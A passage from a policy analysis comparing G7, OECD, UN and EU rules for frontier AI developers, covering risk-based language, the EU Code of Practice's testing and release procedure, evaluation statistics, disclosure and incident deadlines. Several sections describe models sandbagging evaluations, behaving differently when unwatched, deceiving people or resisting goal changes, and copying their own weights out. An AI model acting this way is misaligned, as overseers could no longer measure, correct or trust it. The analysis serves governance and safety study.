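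The phrase has also stayed in use while the G7's priorities changed. Kirton splits G7 summit texts into separate commitments and sorts them by subject. He finds that 21 of the 24 AI commitments of 2018 dealt with risks, against only eight of 47 in 2025. The 2018 figure depends on a broad idea of risk. The 24 include promises to encourage investment, support lifelong learning, exchange information on workforce training and promote AI in small companies. Only three of the 24 were not classed as risk commitments, so at least one of these four must have been. Kirton also counts a single sentence about involving women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people as three commitments. Still, a fall from 88% to 17% is probably too large to be an effect of the coding.

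G7 leaders promised to promote "human-centric AI" in 2018, and in May 2026 the G7 digital ministers endorsed "human-centric adoption" of AI that is "secure, responsible and trustworthy". The 2023 wording was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The ministers' declaration does not mention democratic values, and it mentions human rights only in the part about children online.

### "Risk-based"

A risk-based rule sets stricter requirements for AI that could do more harm. That leaves open what counts as harm and who decides how much harm is likely.

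In the EU, legislators made much of that decision in advance. The European Commission's *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI Act as "risk-based rules" for specific uses of AI. A company that recruits staff with AI cannot avoid the high-risk category just because it trusts its software, and a frontier developer cannot simply opt out of the systemic-risk class.

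The G7 asks organisations to follow its Hiroshima principles in a way that is "commensurate to the risks", and each organisation estimates those risks itself. Two developers with equally capable models could estimate the risks differently and take different precautions, and both could reasonably say that they had followed the principles.

The OECD's Recommendation refers to a "systematic risk management approach" in each phase of a system's life, but does not use the phrase "risk-based". Its approach is closer to what the G7 means by that phrase than to what the EU means, since it describes something companies do and leaves governments free to regulate or not.

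In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly listed wider gaps between rich and poor countries among the risks of badly designed or misused AI. It also wanted safety standards to "promote, not hinder, digital transformation". On this view, a rule that slows the spread of AI does some harm, which a regulator concerned only with dangerous capabilities might not consider.

In the resolution, the Assembly also called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Taken literally, this could prohibit more than the EU does. But the Assembly did not list any such systems or assign anyone to identify them.

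### "Interoperable"

Engineers call two systems interoperable if they can work together without being identical. Applied to regulation, the word suggests that countries can keep different rules as long as a company can comply with them together, for instance by using one safety test to satisfy regulators in both Brussels and Tokyo.

The texts make only limited commitments to interoperability. The OECD recommends that governments cooperate on interoperable policies "as appropriate". The UN General Assembly wanted "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards" to prevent fragmentation, but the same resolution encouraged states to act while "implementing their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". The G7 lets jurisdictions take "their own unique approaches". Article 1 of the EU's AI Act refers to "harmonised" rules, which means the same rules in all 27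 member states, but it doesn't commit the EU to accept a test that a company has passed outside the EU.

The drafts of the Global Digital Compact suggest why diplomats like the word "interoperable". The first version, in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, had "equitable international data governance" as one of its goals. By the second revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 26 June, the drafters had replaced "international" with "interoperable". The final text has "interoperable data governance approaches", in the plural. The goal had changed from common rules to rules that can coexist. The goal on AI softened in a similar way, from "Govern emerging technologies" to "Strengthen international governance" in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact Rev.1* and finally to "Enhance".

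### Whether shared principles make rules compatible

Optimists argue that agreeing on principles now prevents conflicts between laws later. When the OECD revised its principles in May 2024, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called them "a blueprint for global interoperability on AI policy". Amandeep Singh Gill, then the UN's technology envoy, had similar hopes for the Compact, which he described in *Global Digital Compact* as containing the "first truly universal agreement" on governing AI internationally (Gill, 2024).

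The definition of an AI system is good evidence for this view. If two laws define AI systems in the same way, a company only has to work out once which of its products are covered. Principles can also become law. The expert group's seven principles of 2019 were not binding, but five years later the EU had a law with enforceable rules on several of the same subjects, including transparency.

But that required a legislature, which neither the G7 nor the UN has. The OECD's common definition also covers only the term "AI system". The OECD does not define a general-purpose *model*, the term that determines whether a frontier developer has duties under the AI Act.

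The opposing argument is that states agree on these principles because the principles settle nothing. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American resolution (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*), and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one (Li, 2024, *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*). Li, writing in a Chinese state newspaper, presents the Chinese resolution as an expression of China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. G7 governments use much of the same vocabulary alongside references to democratic values. If China and the G7 can both claim the words "human-centric" and "trustworthy", the words rule out little that either wants to do.

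The G7's guiding principles give this argument some support, since they use the word "appropriate" about twenty times in five pages. The first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, also gives it some. The co-chairs' summary, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including the need for countries to cooperate "to identify areas of possible convergence".

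The objection goes too far if it means that the wording doesn't matter to states. UN drafts often pass under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a state objects before a deadline. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states broke the silence on the Compact. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) likewise reports that consensus was hard to reach. Diplomats would be unlikely to contest wording they thought was empty. The Compact covers much besides AI, though, so these disputes are only weak evidence about its AI principles.

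The principles help least when they conflict. The G7 wants developers to publish their systems' limitations and also to keep those systems secure, but a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards can help an attacker as well as a customer. UNESCO's members admitted that there may be "tensions" between their principles, including between transparency and security, and recommended a "contextual assessment" in each case. The OECD asks readers to consider its principles "as a whole". Neither body ranks its principles, so developers can cite the same list to justify publishing everything or very little.

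## What developers are asked to do about severe risks

A developer cannot tell from a list of principles which tests to run or which results should stop a release. The EU gives far more detail on both than the G7 or the UN, in one short article of law and a forty-page chapter of a voluntary code on how to comply with that article.

### Article 55 of the AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties, on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model. They must evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.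 Wilson Sonsini listed the same four duties in August 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had changed other parts of the Act.

Article 55 names no particular risk, sets no pass mark and gives no minimum time for testing. Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, meeting a European harmonised standard once one exists, or convincing the Commission that another method is adequate. The EU Code of Practice also informs how the Commission judges these other methods, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

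The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission and the board of member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide the safety chapter into ten commitments. They add that keeping these commitments is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its legal duties, so the AI Office could still find a provider in breach of those duties even if it had kept all ten.

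### The safety framework and the risks it covers

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it will assess and limit the systemic risks of its models. For each main risk, the framework divides models into tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are and describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. These estimates can be ranges of dates and can draw on other companies' forecasts. At the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, participants discussed combining their forecasts into one for the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

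The framework must also specify who in the company is responsible. Samwald and colleagues distinguish four roles. In a large company, a board committee would typically oversee risk management, and the executives who run research or products would "own" the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors how they manage those risks. An internal audit team or something similar then checks whether the arrangement works. Separating the roles makes sense because a head of product who has promised a launch date is badly placed to decide whether the launch is safe. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this commitment, concentrates on the four roles because they most needed clarification.

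Every signatory must assess four risks. Three also appear in Recital 110: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control, which in the chapter includes models that deceive people or resist changes to their goals. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or senior decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people do not notice the influence.

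Signatories must look for other systemic risks too. The chapter's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and "non-human welfare". A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios of how the harm might happen, which shape their later analysis.

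### Testing the model

A model's score on a dangerous task depends partly on how hard the testers try. If they ask a few blunt questions and the model refuses, they learn little about its abilities. Samwald and colleagues therefore require testers to be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people who might misuse it. Testers can give the model more time and computation, connect it to tools, fine-tune it, or use a version with few or no safeguards.

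The company can largely choose its own tests, provided that its methods are at least "state of the art". Besides question sets and attempts to break the safeguards, the chapter's examples include human uplift studies, in which researchers typically give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model, and compare the results. Such a study measures how much the model helps people more directly than testing the model alone, though it takes longer and costs more. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

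The company must then estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can give a probability distribution or use a word such as "moderate" or "critical". This flexibility is sensible where data are poor, as they are for loss of control, but it makes different companies' estimates hard to compare.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company does not need them for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators are not independent if they depend financially on the developer in any way, which could be a problem for small testing firms that earn most of their income from two or three AI companies.

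After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

### Deciding whether to release it

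A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The chapter sets no numerical limits for these risks. Each company sets its own limits, defines its risk tiers by measurable capabilities, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

Suppose the hypothetical developer measures biological risk with a set of laboratory-planning tasks. It judges that a model that solves 60% of them could give a novice serious help, so it starts its third tier at that score. Because its testers may have missed some ability, it applies a margin of 10 percentage points and treats any model that scores 50% or more as a third-tier model. Its new model scores 53%, so the developer must add stricter safeguards and repeat the assessment before it can go ahead. Without the margin, the model would be in the second tier and the developer could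 release it with its usual safeguards.

Those stricter safeguards might include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse more requests, or limiting access to vetted users. They have to withstand deliberate attack, and which safeguards are sufficient depends on how the developer releases the model. A filter on the developer's servers can protect a chatbot, but it is useless once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

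For the same reason, developers must guard the model's weights (its parameters). A thief who copies them has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say companies must at least prepare for an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Companies have to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if they expect one to attack. Their plans must also cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

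The developer sets all this out in a Model Report to the AI Office. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it no longer would. The report includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The developer must also describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. It must submit the report by the day of release but does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

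The hypothetical developer might notify the Commission on 4 January 2027 that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and plan to release it on 1 September. It would have to complete its framework within four weeks, by 1 February, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. During training, it would run quicker, mostly automated tests at points chosen in advance. If it advertised for external evaluators for 20 business days and then gave them 20 more to test, it would have to start advertising by 7 July, which would leave no time to fix anything before release. A score of 53% on the biology tasks would mean a second round, so a careful developer would start in the spring.

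The Model Report is due on 1 September. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 September, as long as it sends without delay a shorter version that gives its reasons for proceeding. After that, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months for as long as the model is among its most capable and continues to change.

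### The Hiroshima Code's eleven actions

The G7's Hiroshima Code covers many of the same topics in eight pages. The table matches each of its eleven actions with the closest part of Article 55 or the EU Code.

| Hiroshima action | Closest EU counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Article 55(1)(a) and (b); safety commitments 1 to 5 | EU signatories set limits in advance and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
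| 2. Deal with weaknesses and misuse after release | Monitoring under safety commitment 3; safety commitment 9 | EU signatories also give outside evaluators free access |
| 3. Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Safety commitment 10, in part | In the EU the full report goes to the AI Office |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Article 55(1)(c); safety commitment 9 | The G7 emphasises sharing between organisations, the EU reporting to authorities |
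| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Safety commitments 1 and 8 | The EU chapter separates the roles of those who create risks and those who check them |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Article 55(1)(d); safety commitment 6 | The EU chapter defines a minimum attacker |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | None in Article 55 or the safety chapter | Article 50 of the AI Act covers it |
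| 8. Prioritise research on safety and other risks | None | The EU chapter only encourages progress in safety methods |
| 9. Prioritise AI for the climate, health and education | None | |
| 10. Help develop international standards and use them | Article 55(2), in part | EU providers can use a standard to show compliance but need not help to write it |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Copyright chapter, in part | Separate EU law covers personal data |

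The EU's rules on AI models omit watermarking, the seventh action, but its rules on AI systems require it. Under Article 50, companies whose products generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, as Wilson Sonsini explains. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The hypothetical developer offers a chatbot as well as the model behind it, so it is legally bound by this rule, while the G7 only recommends something similar.

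The match for the eleventh action is looser. In the copyright chapter, reproduced on the EU AI Act site, signatories commit to a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The G7 encourages "appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property without giving further detail.

The research priorities and global challenges have no real counterpart in the EU's rules for frontier models. They would be hard to enforce through a law with fines. A regulator can check whether a company has tested a model for cyberattack skills, but it could hardly prove that the company had paid too little attention to the climate crisis. A voluntary code can include such aims because nobody has to decide when a company has breached them.

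The most important thing the G7 approach lacks is a decision procedure. Under the Hiroshima Code, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But they do not have to write down beforehand what counts as substantial, add a margin for error, or repeat the assessment when a model exceeds the limit. The G7 also has no equivalent of the advance notification, the confidential report to a regulator, or the rule that whoever monitors the risks must not run the business that creates them.

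Under the Hiroshima Code alone, the hypothetical developer would be asked to test the model at several points before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders, and to reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and publish a transparency report. It would have no deadline in January and no file to submit to an authority in September. It could go ahead if it judged a score of 53% tolerable with its usual safeguards.

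The G7 has since moved somewhat closer to the EU's concerns. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports on an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October 2026. The French chair's statement afterwards mentioned unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, a term the Hiroshima Code does not use. The ministers discussed measures that providers *could* take at every stage of development, including before release, but did not add any of them to the Code.

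### What the UN asks

The UN asks very little of developers directly. General Assembly resolution 78/265 mentions security and testing before release, but only as measures for governments to encourage. Developers do not have to send the UN anything before releasing a model.

The main UN text for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The G7 refers developers to these principles, although they are not specific to AI. Companies that follow them find out how their business may harm people's rights, try to prevent the harm and help to put it right. A developer could apply the principles to a biased recruitment tool without much difficulty, but would get less help from them in deciding whether a model's score of 53% on a biology test is dangerously high.

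The General Assembly cannot bind companies and has no inspectors or laboratory to check what they do. Most UN members also have little political incentive to negotiate a detailed protocol for weapons tests. They have no frontier developer on their territory, and for many of them the more pressing problem is getting access to AI at all. The protocol would take diplomats a lot of effort to negotiate and would concern only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China.

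### Who writes the tests

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard yet specifies these protocols and tools for the most dangerous capabilities.

The overdue standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for high-risk AI systems will not fill this gap. According to the European Commission, they cover topics such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove that the company is in breach. Signatories to the Code of Practice get no such presumption.

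In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have these standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Under one measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard is for providers of high-risk systems, so the hypothetical developer cannot use it to show that it has tested its model properly under Article 55.

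The main global standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish many of their technology standards jointly. One of these, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The European Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, but it found that the aims and definitions of this one did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, so it asked for a European standard instead. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may have orderly procedures for AI, but certification is not evidence that a particular model cannot help to build a weapon.

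Much of the practical work on testing frontier models takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies that test AI, including the EU's AI Office. They run joint exercises to find out how to test models in comparable ways. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with software tools, which makes them harder to test than a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

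The Network writes no binding rules, but its methods could reach companies through the EU and the G7. Under the EU chapter, signatories must take account of risk information from the Network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. In May 2026 the G7 ministers announced talks with Network members and the OECD to make risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. 春夏冬 reports that the chair's statement in October named the Network, ISO and the IEC, and the European standards bodies among those whose work the G7 could use. For now, developers and the evaluators they hire choose most of the tests themselves.

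### How far evaluations can support these decisions

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If the hypothetical developer's model plans a difficult experiment correctly, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The decision to release a model usually rests on this kind of failure.

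Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness, and here simple statistics show how large it is. Suppose testers attack the chatbot 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. A system that fails once in every 100 attempts would still pass such a test about 5% of the time, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A run of 300 tests without a failure is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 out of 100,000 similar attempts after release would succeed. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even that assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the testers, but the more inventive attackers will use different ones.

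Comparing results between companies is also difficult. For biological risks, GovAI finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. They have mostly evaluated models as released to the public, and less consistently under other arrangements, such as special access for trusted users, who may get a version with fewer restrictions. GovAI also finds that outsiders can see little of how companies respond to worrying results. The tests can still be useful, but a regulator who reads "moderate risk" in two reports cannot assume that the two models are equally dangerous.

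A more fundamental difficulty is that frontier models sometimes notice they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Samwald and colleagues (2025) define deception to include sandbagging, in which a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Signatories must use techniques that minimise this risk.

Those techniques probably work better for some risks than for others. If a model hides its knowledge of biology, testers may be able to bring it out by fine-tuning the model on similar problems. Loss of control is harder to test for, because it depends largely on what the model would choose to do when it believed nobody was watching. Good behaviour in what the model takes to be a test is weak evidence of that, and further training might change the behaviour the testers wanted to observe. Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects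 a test, but the drafters warn that such reasoning may become harder for people to understand.

Developers are usually advised to combine several methods rather than rely on one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science of general-purpose AI by over 100 experts, with an advisory panel from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It recommends layering several approaches, including threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reports, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The AI Office has taken a similar line. At the signatories' meeting on 17 July 2026, it presented ways to learn from how people use a model after release, as CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports. This helps with harms that build up slowly,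 but it is little help against a biological attack, where the first real evidence could be the disaster itself.

Current evaluations can therefore provide fairly good grounds for holding a model back or adding safeguards. They provide weaker grounds for concluding that a very capable model is safe, and for loss of control in particular, that conclusion also needs other evidence.

### Companies that set their own limits

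The uncertainty would matter less if someone other than the developer decided how much risk was acceptable. Suppose a competitor of the hypothetical developer uses the same laboratory tasks but starts its third tier at 70% and applies a five-point margin, which puts its cutoff at 65%. A model that scored 53% would need stricter safeguards at the first company but could be released with the usual ones at the second, although both had followed the procedure in the EU chapter.

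Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces rules using definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. The chapter's glossary partly supports this argument. It defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best, so the companies collectively help set the standard that the AI Office applies to each of them.

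Competition can also raise the limits. Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further than it otherwise would if a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards.

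Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that nobody yet knows the right limits. An official who wrote a 60% test score into law would be guessing and would know less about the model than its developer, and the test might be obsolete within a year. The companies' discretion also has bounds. Their tiers for the four main risks must be measurable, and at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. They must justify each limit to the AI Office, which sees the full framework and can reject the reasoning, since following the Code does not prove compliance.

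This is a good argument for letting companies propose the limits, but a less convincing one for letting them make the final decision, which the AI Act does not allow. The AI Office can challenge a limit effectively only if it can compare that limit with others, and GovAI's findings suggest that it often cannot. At this stage, common tests would help more than a common limit, because the Office could then see that one company stops at 50% and another at 65%.

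Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them. The hypothetical developer would have to disclose that it had chosen a 10-point margin, and its competitor would have to disclose that it had chosen a five-point one. The AI Office would still have to decide whether five points were enough.

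## What developers must disclose, and to whom

The EU requires developers to inform regulators, the businesses that build on their models, and the public. The G7 asks only for a public report, and the UN has no disclosure procedure for companies. The EU's AI Office can question a developer's safety margin only if the developer tells it what the margin is. Customers need other facts, such as which kinds of input a model accepts and what its licence allows, and the public can check only what a developer publishes.

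### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data (Wilson Sonsini, note to clients, August 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk must prepare more than this.

| Document | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, data, training compute, energy use |
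| Information for downstream companies | Businesses that build on the model | Abilities and limits, permitted uses, technical requirements |
| Training-content summary | The public | Main sources of training data |
| Copyright policy | No set recipient | How the provider complies with EU copyright law |
| Safety framework, Model Report and incident reports (systemic risk only) | AI Office; national authorities in some cases | Risks, test results, safeguards, serious incidents |

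Signatories of the EU Code of Practice can prepare both the technical documentation and the downstream information with one form, included in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025). The form lists the intended recipients of each item. The hypothetical developer would enter the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the energy it used for training, which only the authorities could request. A software company that builds a legal research tool on the model would get other entries, such as the file formats the model accepts and the uses the developer forbids. If the software company needs more information to meet its own legal duties, the developer normally has 14 days to provide it.

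The training-content summary is the only one of the four basic documents that a provider must publish. It follows a template from the European Commission, with sections on public datasets, licensed data, websites, user data and synthetic data. For websites, a large provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it collected. A novelist could therefore learn that the provider had copied a particular book-sharing site, but not whether her novel was in the data. A small site might not be listed.

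The copyright policy is mostly an internal document. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of it but does not require them to. Signatories must use up-to-date technology to detect opt-outs from data mining.

For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready for the AI Office for at least ten years after release. Under the safety chapter, as published by the European Commission (2025), signatories publish shortened versions of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the published versions must include at least a high-level account of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

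*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, says the AI Act does not require companies to report on the risks they face or create. This is right for most companies, but frontier developers must report such risks to the AI Office. The claim is more accurate for *public* reporting, because frontier developers are expected to publish summaries only under certain conditions, and the code that sets this expectation is voluntary.

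### How the G7's Reporting Framework works

Every stage of the Reporting Framework is public. To take part, a developer must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an international group that works with the OECD), or that has adopted the OECD's AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part.

The developer then answers the questionnaire itself. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an analysis published by the Brookings Institution. The sections cover:

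1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency about advanced AI systems
4. governance and the handling of incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. research on safety and social risks
7. benefits for people and the world

The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials then check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, so a company could claim to test every model for biological risks and the OECD would publish the claim without asking for evidence.

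The OECD publishes each report in full and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. It stresses that a listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it follows the Hiroshima Code. Organisations must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD can delist one that misses this deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. Since officials do not verify the answers, they would probably learn of a contradiction only from a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower.

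*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, explains that version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework kept the seven sections, changed some questions and added multiple-choice answers alongside the free text. According to the OECD (2026), the new version also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it, and takes account of AI agents.

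Multiple choice should make the answers easier to compare, but readers can learn little from a ticked box about how well a company does something. The larger gap, according to Saeri and colleagues, is that companies still do not have to state which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. The hypothetical developer could report, without mentioning biology, that it assesses risks and restricts access to its models.

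### Who has reported

*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 first responses, published in April 2025. The OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0 of the framework on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Most of the increase did not come from frontier developers. Of the 31 organisations, 15 had not reported under the first version, and of those only Cohere, a Canadian company, is known mainly for building large language models. Nine of the 15 are French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, and France held the G7 presidency that year. The organisations that have reported under both versions include a Korean preparatory school.

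OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported under both versions. Google probably has too, although the company name is missing from the relevant rows of the OECD's list. Meta, xAI (the developer of Grok) and the French developer Mistral had never reported by the end of November, although Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to complete a report. Amazon and SoftBank made the same pledge but have published nothing since their 2025 reports, which are both now more than a year old. The OECD's rules allow it to delist them.

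The absentees differ slightly in the EU. The European Commission lists Amazon and Mistral as signatories to the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta is not listed, but the AI Act's documentation and copyright duties still apply to xAI and Meta.

### What the reports contain

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of someone else's AI. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one report describes company policy while the other describes a product.

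Most of the answers were also too general to verify. Companies described adversarial testing but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Many did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. Some large developers answered mainly with links to their own policy documents, which they can change without updating the report.

The questionnaire was partly to blame. Many questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies predictably tended to answer yes. Version 2.0 separates developers from deployers, which may reduce the confusion over roles, but having companies choose from a list of options doesn't make their answers easier to verify.

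The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* drew on the first 20 reports. It found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and told clients about them in contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). That pattern is plausible, but the OECD could only compare what companies wrote about themselves, so a large company with a good policy department may look better than a small one with careful engineers.

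Companies told researchers that filling in the questionnaire helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. These benefits don't depend on anyone reading the report, which matters because about half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not its details.

Companies tend to leave out some risks when they choose what to disclose. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that were not publicly listed, and a company can work on a risk without writing about it. Even so, the risks a company discusses most in voluntary disclosures are not necessarily the ones it considers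 gravest.

### Reporting serious incidents

Regulators need prompt reports of incidents as well as descriptions of company policy. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

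The EU Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

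The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the incident. Indirect involvement counts, and so does a reasonable suspicion of involvement. Companies have less time to report stolen model weights than a death because a thief can copy or misuse the weights within hours, and an early warning may still limit the damage.

The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Otherwise, companies would have a good reason to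 investigate slowly.

#### A breach at the hypothetical developer

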